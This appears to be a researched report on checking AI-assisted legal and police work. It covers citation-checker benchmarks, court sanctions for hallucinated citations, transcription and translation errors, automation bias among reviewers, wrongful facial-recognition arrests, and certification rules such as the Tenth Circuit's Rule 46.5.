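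0.98³⁰ ≈ 55%

The lawyer would therefore find nothing wrong in the sample more than half the time, even though the chronology very probably contains an error. Real entries often contain several claims, which makes an error even more likely.

A larger sample can still easily miss a single error. If exactly one of the 120 entries is wrong, a sample of 30 has a 25% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the lawyer would need to check 114 entries, so they might as well check all 120. At five minutes each, that takes ten hours.

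Sampling is still useful for deciding whether a draft is worth checking. If 6 of 30 sampled entries are wrong, the firm should fix the instructions and generate a new draft. A sample may also be enough for an internal summary that only helps lawyers decide what to read next, because they will open the documents before relying on anything in it.

Even a full check misses some errors. If the checker catches and corrects 80% of them, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%, but the chance that at least one error remains is still about 38%. The firm should therefore have a second person check the few entries the motion depends on.

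### What software can catch

Some software can reduce the number of errors before a person starts checking. The table gives a rough judgment of how well four techniques would deal with the errors in the invented chronology.

| Technique | Missing source | Wrong quotation | Unsupported claim | Misleading context | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting quotations first | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
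| Checking each claim against its passage | Partly | Partly | Usually | No | No |
| A second model with access to the documents | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Repeated runs | Often | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |

In the quotations-first approach, the model selects passages word for word, and ordinary software checks that each one appears in the named document. The model then writes the chronology using only those passages. This would have stopped the invented document in entry 2. If the software also compared quotations in the finished text with the originals, it would catch the "must not" in entry 3. The model could still misread the proposal in entry 4, and the chronology would omit the compliance officer's email if the model didn't select it.

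A claim-against-passage check uses a model to test whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. LegalLens used a similar method to match complaints with class actions. The check works well for entry 4, because a proposal to remove a warning doesn't entail that anyone removed it. But it would approve entry 5 if the model were given only the quoted sentence. Giving the model the whole thread would help, but it would then have to identify which parts matter.

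A second model that can search the documents can try all four questions and look for omissions. But it may repeat the first model's mistakes, so Taranukhin and Shwartz want an expert to confirm the second model's labels on high-risk claims.

Running the model several times shows where its output is unstable. If two drafts describe an email as an order and a third describes it as a question, somebody should read the email. Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence, because a model that misreads an email the same way 90% of the time will repeat the error in all three independent runs about 73% of the time. Repetition may be more useful for catching omissions, because different runs may include different events. If each draft has a 40% chance of including the April 9 email, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three independent drafts will include it.

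### A benchmark of citation checkers

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how well models check citations to court decisions. Their dataset, LePhantomCite, contains 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty. For 1,000 of the texts, they took excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 are statements of what a case decided, written by language models and checked by hand.

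The inserted errors were of five kinds:

- a citation that leads to no case
- a citation that leads to a different case from the one named
- a wrong page number
- a quotation with one or two words replaced by synonyms
- a changed description of what the court decided

The researchers tested the models on 390 of the texts. As agents, the models could search a free database of court decisions and the web, taking up to 30 steps per text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had similar tools but used its own method.

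| Checker | Errors found (recall) | Flags that were correct (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

Searching improved GPT-5's recall by 26 percentage points, but about six in ten of its flags were still false alarms. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors. A lawyer who wants to find every error would prefer GPT-5's results, while a court clerk with hundreds of briefs to screen might prefer Claude Code's. Newer models would probably do better than either.

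In a real brief, a larger share of the flags would probably be wrong, because a quarter of the citations in the dataset are faulty. If only 2% were faulty, the checkers caught errors and flagged correct citations at the same rates as in the test, and each flag counted as one citation, GPT-5's precision would fall to roughly 4% and Claude Code's to 17%.

The GPT-5 agent found 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misdescribed decisions, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. The paper concludes that misdescribed decisions are the hardest errors to detect, but these figures contradict that. The agent did poorly on page numbers partly because free databases often lack them. About 20% of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

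Missing data also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from the free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A lawyer who deleted every flagged citation would remove some good authority. The agents also found more than ten human errors in the original briefs.

Liu and colleagues warn that inserted errors may differ from those in real filings. The results also don't transfer directly to chronologies. A chronology should be easier to check in one respect, since the firm holds all the documents and doesn't need a commercial database to open them. But emails depend on context more than published decisions do, and the benchmark didn't test whether the agents could find omitted evidence.

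### Three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher*

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case, District Judge Failla questioned a lawyer under oath about his brief, which cited 60 cases, 14 of them nonexistent. He testified that he had run some of his arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again." Judge Failla gave her findings in February 2026.

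He suggested that these checks had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe him, because his account was incoherent. She concluded that he had used AI to generate the false citations and had never properly verified them. There is only his testimony that the three rounds took place, so we can learn little from the case about how accurate those tools are. It does show that such checks are of little use if nobody opens the cited cases.

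Looking up the citations would have exposed the problem. Within two days of the filing, a lawyer for another defendant emailed the lawyer who filed the brief a list of the faulty ones. It covered at least 13 cases that didn't exist and eight real ones that didn't contain the words he had quoted. He had given up his subscription to a legal database because of the cost. He knew he could use one at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time to go.

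His later filings contained more errors. In one, he attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 ruling on fake citations, but the words came from an article about it. In another, he cited a case called *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, but the citation leads to a criminal appeal in the published reports. The real *Himmelstein* decision he needed was on the pages of his opponent's brief that he had cited.

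### Errors that courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin's public database of errors in court filings labels material as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented. These categories are similar to the first three questions of the claim check. His entry for *Neal v. Frayer*, a Maryland case from November 2025, lists one fabricated case, one false quotation and three misrepresented cases. Checking only whether the cited cases exist would have caught the fabricated case but missed the other errors.

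Government lawyers make these errors too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court confirmed that a federal prosecutor's office had filed a response with fabricated quotations and misrepresented holdings. In a February ruling, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, found that a lawyer had used AI to draft much or all of a reply brief without verifying it. The brief contained quotations, citations and assertions that the cited cases didn't support.

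The database is growing quickly. The Straits Times counted 1,116 US cases among the roughly 1,600 entries in June 2026. By October 10 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 US cases, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company.

These counts aren't error rates, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many errors went unnoticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions. People also send him cases, so part of the growth in the counts may come from greater attention to the problem.

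### Transcripts and translations

A chronology may also draw on recorded sales calls or on emails in other languages. If software transcribed or translated them, the chronology can match the transcript or translation exactly and still be wrong about what someone said or wrote.

Speech recognition models can invent passages because they produce likely text even when the sound is unclear or nobody is speaking. In a 2024 study, Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran OpenAI's Whisper on more than 13,000 short recordings. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions included harmful content, such as references to violence. Invented passages were more common in recordings with long pauses and among speakers with aphasia, a language disorder.

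Ordinary mistakes also affect some speakers more than others. Researchers measure them with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large technology companies on interviews and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Both studies are too old to give error rates for current software, but the firm should still test its own tool separately on each accent, language and type of recording. An average over all the calls could hide poor results for one group of witnesses.

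A transcript with a low word error rate can still be unsafe to quote. If the software drops "not" from "I did not approve the script," the witness appears to admit approving it, yet that one error in a thousand-word interview gives an error rate of only 0.1%. The software may also attribute a sentence to the wrong speaker. If it transcribes "liver" as "river" in a recorded call, a search for "liver" will miss the call, and nobody may ever listen to it.

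The firm should treat the machine transcript as an index to the recording. Before a lawyer relies on a passage, a reviewer should listen to it and the audio around it, and confirm who is speaking. The reviewer should also check any long silence for which the transcript contains text. If a poor recording makes words unclear, the reviewer should mark them "inaudible" rather than guess.

Machine translations are harder to check because a sentence can read fluently even when its meaning has changed. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a police officer in Kansas used Google Translate to ask a Spanish speaker for permission to search his car. The Spanish question could mean "Can I find the car?" A federal judge suppressed the drugs found in the search because the government hadn't shown that the man understood and freely consented. Translating the text back into English is a weak test because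 the second translation may restore the intended meaning by chance.

A machine translation is good enough for sorting a large collection and deciding which calls or emails a person should examine. The firm needs a qualified human translator before it quotes a foreign-language passage in a filing or asks a witness to sign a translated statement. It also needs one if the dispute depends on one word, such as whether a manager wrote that representatives "need not" or "must not" mention liver damage.

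Some procedures expressly require a person to certify a translation or transcript. US immigration courts require an English translation of each foreign-language document, with the translator's signed statement that they are competent and the translation is accurate. The officer in charge of a deposition, which is testimony under oath before trial, must certify that the record is accurate. In other cases, lawyers should find out what the court requires and keep the original recording or text so that the other side's translator can check the translation against it.

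## Making human review catch errors

A paralegal who has to check all 120 entries in the firm's chronology may check the first thirty against their source documents, find no errors and approve the other ninety after a glance. The log would show the same 120 approvals under the paralegal's name as it would after a careful check.

### How a check becomes a formality

Automation bias often starts as a sensible habit, since trusting the next entry after thirty correct ones usually saves time and does no harm. But the reviewer's job is to catch the rare wrong entry, and people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A more accurate model may therefore make its reviewers less alert, although fewer errors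 may still get through because there are fewer to miss.

Fatigue and deadlines make this worse. If a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer can check 12 entries an hour, so a supervisor who demands 30 is asking them to skip steps. Fluent explanations can also weaken a check, because a reviewer may judge whether the explanation sounds right instead of opening the document.

Some reviewers notice an error and still let it through. A contract reviewer who needs a partner's permission to delay a filing has little reason to keep objecting if the deadline never changes. Reviewers need the authority to stop the process, and managers shouldn't penalize them for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

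### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the plaintiff's papers. They have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which companies that buy old debts had won default judgments. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award and 32% needed amended papers.

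The researchers then worked with court attorneys and judges to build a Default Assistant. For each requirement, the software retrieves the relevant pages, and the language model GPT-4.1 applies the quotations-first approach to them. The model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied," with an explanation that cites the verified quotations and tables. The reviewer, who can open the cited page, makes the decision.

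To test it, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Three other people had annotated each case, and their majority answer counted as correct.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per requirement | 88% | 94% |
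| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Defects that should have prevented judgment: caught | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Defects that should have reduced the award: caught | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Defects in the debtor's address: caught | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |

The improvements in average accuracy and time are unlikely to be due to chance, but the defect counts are too small to show which kinds of error the assistant helps people catch.

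The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But they also accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without the assistant had judged correctly, which Worledge and colleagues call over-reliance. Over-reliance affected few cases for any one requirement but appeared across requirements. The gains from accepting correct advice were larger than the losses from over-reliance.

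The accuracy figures suggest that deference wasn't the only problem. By these figures, about 100 of the 1,428 recommendations that the students saw were wrong, and the students made about 90 wrong decisions. They caught most of the wrong recommendations, so fewer than about 50 of their wrong decisions came from accepting bad advice. In most of the other cases, students probably overruled correct advice, although some may have run out of time, which made the website mark the unfinished requirements as satisfied.

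The assistant alone would have been right about 93% of the time, so the students added only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. On one requirement, whether the plaintiff had asked for more than the complaint did, they lowered accuracy from 93% to 91%.

Court staff might do better because they know the work, or worse because they have less time. The students' average times imply just over four minutes per case with the assistant and nearly six without it. The students used the assistant for only one session, and their reliance on it may change over months. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

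### Judges, examiners and other experts

Judges seem to resist advice from software more than the term "automation bias" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and found no evidence of over-reliance. In the first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see the recommendations. In another study, the tool's influence declined over time.

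Judges had reasons to be skeptical of these tools. In one set of validation studies, when pretrial tools scored a person who went on to offend or miss court and one who didn't, they rated the first as riskier only 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges also had information that the software lacked. Overriding the software improved some judges' decisions and worsened others'. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although that address predicted little.

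The choice of participants may explain why some studies find automation bias and others don't. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find it used experts on tasks from their own field.

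Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Forensic examiners face a similar risk when software proposes candidates. In 2012 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners lists of candidate prints from a database search and secretly changed the position of the true match. Examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. In an experiment published in 2025, 149 people compared a photo of a culprit with three faces that software had supposedly selected, each shown with a confidence score. The researchers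 had assigned the scores at random, yet participants most often misidentified the face with the highest score as the culprit.

These results suggest that a firm has to use its own material to test whether its reviewers defer to the software.

### When police treat a face match as an identification

Facial recognition software compares a photo of an unknown person with a database and returns the most similar faces. Police rules usually treat a match as only a lead.

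In 2025 two police departments in North Dakota handled the same match differently. An investigator in West Fargo ran a photo from a bank thief's fake ID through Clearview AI's facial recognition software, which returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, citing Lipps' complaint, reports that West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. A detective in neighboring Fargo obtained a warrant, even though Lipps had a neck tattoo that the woman in the bank's footage lacked.

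In Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, Fargo's police chief at the time explains that the city's detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also run the bank's surveillance photos through the software. Lipps spent nearly six months in jail, partly because of unrelated probation violations, before bank records helped show that she had been in Tennessee. Prosecutors dropped the charges. In December 2026, the city asked a federal judge to throw out her lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

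Police in Florence, Kentucky, made a similar arrest despite a written policy that a match could not establish probable cause, the legal basis for an arrest, without further investigation. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes how a detective matched a police photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio to a man who had tried to cash a suspicious check. In the criminal complaint, the detective wrote only that he had found the photo with "investigative tools" and that the two men matched. Osorio spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska.

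Osorio sued, and in November 2026 District Judge Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he ruled the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. He also denied the detective immunity at this stage. Meredith assumed for this ruling that Osorio's allegations are true, but Osorio still has to prove them.

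In September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project reported at least 16 known wrongful US arrests after false face recognition matches, the highest recent count. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) had counted 15 people in June, and FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases in March. These counts are a poor measure of how often such arrests happen, because a person may never learn that software selected them. British police run about 25,000 searches a month on their national database. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, inspectors reported in November that forces don't record how they use the technology.

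Police often try to confirm a facial recognition match by showing the matched person's photo to an eyewitness. This isn't independent corroboration, because the software chose the person for looking like the culprit. If the match is wrong, the witness sees an innocent lookalike, probably next to people who resemble the culprit less.

Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a lineup 70% of the time, an innocent lookalike chosen by software 50% of the time, and an innocent suspect whom police found another way 10% of the time. An identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 70/50, or 1.4, if software chose the suspect, and by 70/10, or 7, if police found the suspect another way. If the odds start even, the identification raises the probability of guilt to only 58% in the first case, compared with 88% in the second.

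Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* suggests asking what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the crime without the match. A witness picking the person's photo from a lineup wouldn't count, since the witness would never have seen the photo without the match. Phone location, travel records or a fingerprint from the scene could count. Investigators also have to report evidence that the suspect may be innocent. In a Florida case, the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer sought a warrant for Robert Dillon without mentioning that license plate readers hadn't recorded his vehicles in the county around the time of the crime.

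Detroit adopted stricter rules after three false facial recognition matches led to wrongful arrests. A 2024 settlement requires police to have independent evidence before they seek a warrant, and a lineup that directly follows a match isn't enough. According to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023.

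### Police reports drafted by AI

Draft One, a product of the police equipment company Axon, writes a first draft of a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer has to fill in missing details, correct the text and take responsibility for it. This check is difficult because the draft may affect what the officer remembers. The audio also omits anything nobody mentioned, such as a suspect's hand moving toward a pocket.

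Draft One originally didn't keep the first draft, so a defense lawyer couldn't compare it with the signed report. The digital rights group EFF argued that this design made it hard to tell whether an officer was lying about which parts the software wrote.

The best-known evaluation of Draft One is a randomized trial at the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, which Ian Adams and colleagues published in 2024. It found that Draft One did not shorten report writing, but it didn't measure how many errors officers caught. Even a reduction in writing time would have been ambiguous, because officers can save time by not reading the draft.

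Since January 2026, California has required agencies to keep the evidence needed for such a comparison. Under AGORA's text of *California SB 524*, an agency must keep the first draft of an AI-assisted report for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. The draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. The agency's policy must also require each AI-assisted report to name the program and carry a prominent disclosure. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.

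The law doesn't require anyone to measure review quality. A supervisor could measure it by comparing a sample of first drafts with the signed reports and the footage. If an officer signs fifty drafts unchanged, the supervisor can use the footage to check whether the drafts were accurate or the officer didn't read them.

A judge may be unable to rely on a report that discloses AI assistance if the AI's draft isn't provided. In November 2026 an Arizona court released a man accused of drunk driving because his arrest report carried a notice that Truleo, another AI program, had assisted. Pereira and Watts report in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect* that the court could not determine whether the trooper or the AI had written the factual allegations. The department's policy required the trooper to check the draft against the footage and a supervisor to review the draft.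 The ruling didn't end the prosecution.

### Changing how people review

The best-supported change is to have reviewers judge an item before they see the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. With these designs, people followed wrong answers less often than when the answer and an explanation appeared immediately, but they liked the designs less. The task was choosing food ingredients, so the size of the effect may differ in legal work.

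In the drug case, a reviewer could read the manager's email and write one sentence about it before opening the draft entry. If the reviewer wrote "asks whether to remove the warning" and the draft reads "orders removal," someone has to resolve the difference. The software should save the reviewer's original sentence. Otherwise the reviewer may quietly change it, and nobody could later tell whether the AI corrected or misled them, as with the expert in the Redgrave study. Writing the sentence first takes longer than just reading the draft, so it makes most sense for the entries a motion depends on.

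Forensic scientists go further and control the order in which an examiner receives information. They saw the need for this in cases such as that of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom the FBI jailed in 2004 over the Madrid train bombings. A database search had returned his fingerprint as a close match, and several examiners wrongly confirmed it. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that Mayfield's clear print had led examiners to see matching features in the blurred print from Madrid.

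In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner records the features of the crime scene print before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may later revise that record but must document the change. There is strong evidence that irrelevant or premature information biases examiners, but less direct evidence that this procedure makes real casework more accurate. A law firm could similarly give reviewers the original document first, then the draft entry, and finally the firm's theory of the case.

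Requiring the reviewer to cite the source passage makes it harder to approve an entry without opening the document. The reviewer should select the passage, because clicking "agree" under one the AI selected is almost as easy as approving without reading. The evidence for this is indirect. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers, while verifiable evidence reduced it. Their own experiment had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it can't show how much the citations helped. They also cite a study of 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries improved neither reading time nor quality.

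The evidence for rotating reviewers and limiting their workload is mixed. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, people watching a clock hand for rare jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. European airport rules normally limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. But in a British trial covering about 1.2 million breast screenings, having the second reader view the images in a different order from the first, so that the two would tire on different images, didn't increase the number of cancers found. A firm should therefore compare its reviewers' catch rates early and late in a shift before setting a limit. Rotating reviewers between cases may bring fresh attention, but it also loses knowledge of the case, such as the fact that two managers share a surname.

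### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A supervisor can plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Airports test screeners in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Planted errors can also train reviewers. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searched better for rare targets after short periods with many targets and immediate feedback.

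Suppose the firm plants 50 errors across several chronologies and the reviewers catch 35. The catch rate is 35/50, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. If the system makes 200 errors of its own in the same amount of work, and the reviewers catch them equally often, the number that get through is:

200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60

With the interval, this figure ranges from roughly 38 to 88. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take more than 300 planted errors, so a small firm would have to combine results over many months.

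The firm usually doesn't know how many errors the system made, but it can estimate the total from the number reviewers corrected. If they corrected 140 real errors at a catch rate of 70%, the system probably made about 200 (140/0.70), which again leaves 60 uncorrected.

An average catch rate can hide the reviewers' most serious weakness. Suppose 25 of the planted errors cite missing documents and 25 take a quotation out of context. The reviewers catch 24 of the first kind but only 11 of the second. If 150 of the system's 200 real errors are misleading quotations, the reviewers will miss about 86 errors, rather than the 60 expected from their average catch rate of 70%. The planted errors should therefore resemble the system's real ones in kind and proportion. The supervisor should also count the correct entries that reviewers wrongly change, because someone who rejects everything would have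 a perfect catch rate.

Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. A person who replaces "need not" with "must not" may leave a sentence that contradicts the next one. A model that misreads an email may write a whole paragraph consistent with the mistake. Draft One has offered an optional setting that adds obviously wrong sentences to a draft. The setting can show that an officer didn't read the draft at all, but an officer who deletes an absurd sentence may still miss a wrong street name. Planting many errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual.

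The system's own mistakes from earlier cases are a better source of errors for testing reviewers, preferably mistakes that the first reviewer missed and a later check found. The supervisor should plant only a few at a time. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when.

A planted error that reaches a court would be a false statement by the firm, so the procedure has to separate the test from the record:

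1. Someone outside the review team plants the errors in a copy of the draft and keeps a list of the original wording.
2. The reviewers correct the copy.
3. The supervisor restores the original wording of every planted error, caught or missed, and transfers the reviewers' other corrections to the real draft.
4. The software blocks the export until the supervisor has accounted for all the planted errors.

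Nobody should plant errors in original evidence, in documents that the other side will receive, or in a police report or witness statement that someone is about to sign. To test how well reviewers check these kinds of documents, the supervisor can use copies from closed cases. The test results belong in the validation records because they show how reliable the human check was.

### Warning signs in the approval log

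Between tests, supervisors can use the log to see whether reviewers are still checking the AI's outputs. They often watch the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI is wrong. The parole experiment *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, but agreement also rises when the AI is right.

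An independent sample of the AI's outputs gives an estimate of their error rate, which can be used to calculate how many corrections to expect from a reviewer. If a blind sample puts the error rate at 4%, 500 outputs should contain about 20 errors, and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors should correct about 14. If the errors are independent, the chance that such a reviewer would correct none is less than one in a million.

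| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The outputs are nearly all correct | Recode a blind sample of approved items |
| 120 approvals in 12 minutes | The reviewer read everything first and entered the decisions together | Look at when the reviewer opened the documents |
| Approvals with the source unopened | The reviewer used a paper copy | Ask for the supporting passage |
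| Corrections only to spelling and style | The facts are correct | Plant factual errors |
| Nobody ever stops the process | No serious problem has arisen | Ask reviewers privately what happened when they last objected |

A very high override rate also needs attention, because reviewers may be replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Supervisors should avoid setting targets for overrides or time per item, since reviewers can meet them by making trivial edits or leaving documents open without reading them. If a reviewer shows a warning sign, a second person should recheck a sample of that reviewer's approvals before anyone relies on the rest.

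## Certifying the work and offering it in court

An approval log can show that a paralegal checked all 120 entries in the chronology, but the court relies on the lawyer who signs the motion. Two federal rules define what the lawyer certifies by signing.

### What the signature means

Rule 11 requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before filing a complaint, motion or other paper with a federal court. The signer vouches for the factual claims and certifies that the paper has no improper purpose and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. A judge may sanction a lawyer who breaks the rule. An opponent who wants sanctions must first send the signer the sanctions motion and wait 21 days before filing it, so the signer has time to withdraw or correct the paper.

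Rule 11 doesn't apply to discovery, so the drug maker's lawyers sign their response to the document requests under Rule 26(g). That rule requires initial disclosures, such as the list of witnesses a party may use, to be complete and correct as far as the signer knows after a reasonable inquiry. A response to a document request must follow the rules, have no improper purpose and be neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome, but it doesn't carry the same promise of completeness. The official notes from 1983 add that the lawyer must make a reasonable effort to ensure that the client has provided all the responsive documents available to it.

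A lawyer can therefore honestly sign for a review that missed some documents, but the signature is hard to defend if nobody checked for missed documents. If a signer violates Rule 26(g) without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction.

Neither rule mentions AI, and that may not change soon. In October 2026 the federal committee on civil rules was due to consider adding an AI certification to Rule 11. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the agenda materials advised against it on the grounds that judges already have the tools they need.

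Judges have used those tools. In Colorado, two lawyers filed a brief with nearly thirty defective citations, then said they had filed an early draft by mistake. The judge read the version they called correct and found the same kinds of errors. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Attorneys For Submitting Brief With AI-Generated False Citations* reports a $3,000 sanction against the lawyers who signed. A firm that wants to give the same explanation needs a record of which version it checked.

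The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI is a useful guide to what a careful lawyer does, though it isn't binding, because each state sets its own ethics rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate.

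This is sensible for internal summaries, but not for a chronology going into a motion. The opinion is stricter about court filings, for which lawyers have to review the citations and analysis and correct any false statement already made to the court. Lawyers may not leave tasks that need professional judgment to AI alone. Managers have to set policies and train their staff.

### Checks that a lawyer has to do personally

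In July 2026 a California appeals court considered how much of this checking a lawyer can leave to staff. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a lawyer used generative AI to add quotations to an appeal brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them, but she thought he already had, and he filed the brief with invented quotations.

In the opinion, which Reason quotes at length, the judges treated the misunderstanding as secondary. The lawyer's plan would have been wrong even if the paralegal had checked every citation, because the state bar's guidance calls for a lawyer to review AI output and he had a duty to read the main authorities himself. The judges also thought he should have been suspicious of the quotations, because they stated exactly the point he wanted to make and his own earlier research on the issue had found nothing like them. After learning of the problem,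 he waited more than three months to withdraw the false statements. The court ordered him to pay $1,500.

So a paralegal in the drug case can check that each cited case exists and that the quotations match word for word, but a lawyer has to read the cases. *Del Biaggio* concerned legal authorities and binds only California courts. But the same reasoning applies to the few emails the motion depends on, because a lawyer who hasn't read them can't judge whether they prove anything.

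Some judges also require lawyers to make their own arguments in court. In November 2026, a lawyer in Illinois answered nearly every question from Judge Nancy Rosenstengel by reading from a chatbot on his phone, and continued after she told him to argue the case himself. The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom* reports that she has now banned AI from arguments and trials before her.

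### The Tenth Circuit's rule on human verification

The Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Colorado and five other states, has turned this duty into a checklist. Its amended Rule 46.5, published in November 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), anyone who signs a filing will certify that a human independently verified four things:

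- the cited authorities exist
- the quotations and citations are accurate
- each authority supports the proposition for which the filing cites it
- the filing complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations

The Tenth Circuit's final rule gives the certifications "the same force and effect" whether or not AI helped with the filing. The September draft covered only filings that used AI, and Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, still describes the rule that way. National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* had asked whether the draft would require certification from a lawyer who used AI only to fix grammar, and the change removes that question.

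The rule requires verification by a human, who need not be a lawyer, so it seems to permit the division of work that the California court rejected. The signer is still responsible for the result.

The third item on the list is probably the most useful, because it covers misread cases as well as invented ones. In *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*, a man without a lawyer cited real cases with the correct details but described one holding as the opposite of what the court had decided. According to National Law Review's *When the Robot Lies*, the judge struck his objections and didn't let him file corrected ones.

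Under Rule 46.5, the Tenth Circuit can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the filing, or dismiss the appeal. Waiver is troubling because the lawyer's mistake loses the client an argument. The court already had severe sanctions available but has not always used them. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* (2026) describes a lawyer who represented herself and relied on unverified ChatGPT citations. The court ordered her to pay the other side $1,000 but declined to dismiss her appeal. Two months earlier, it had dismissed the appeal of another self-represented plaintiff, who had cited 11 fictitious cases.

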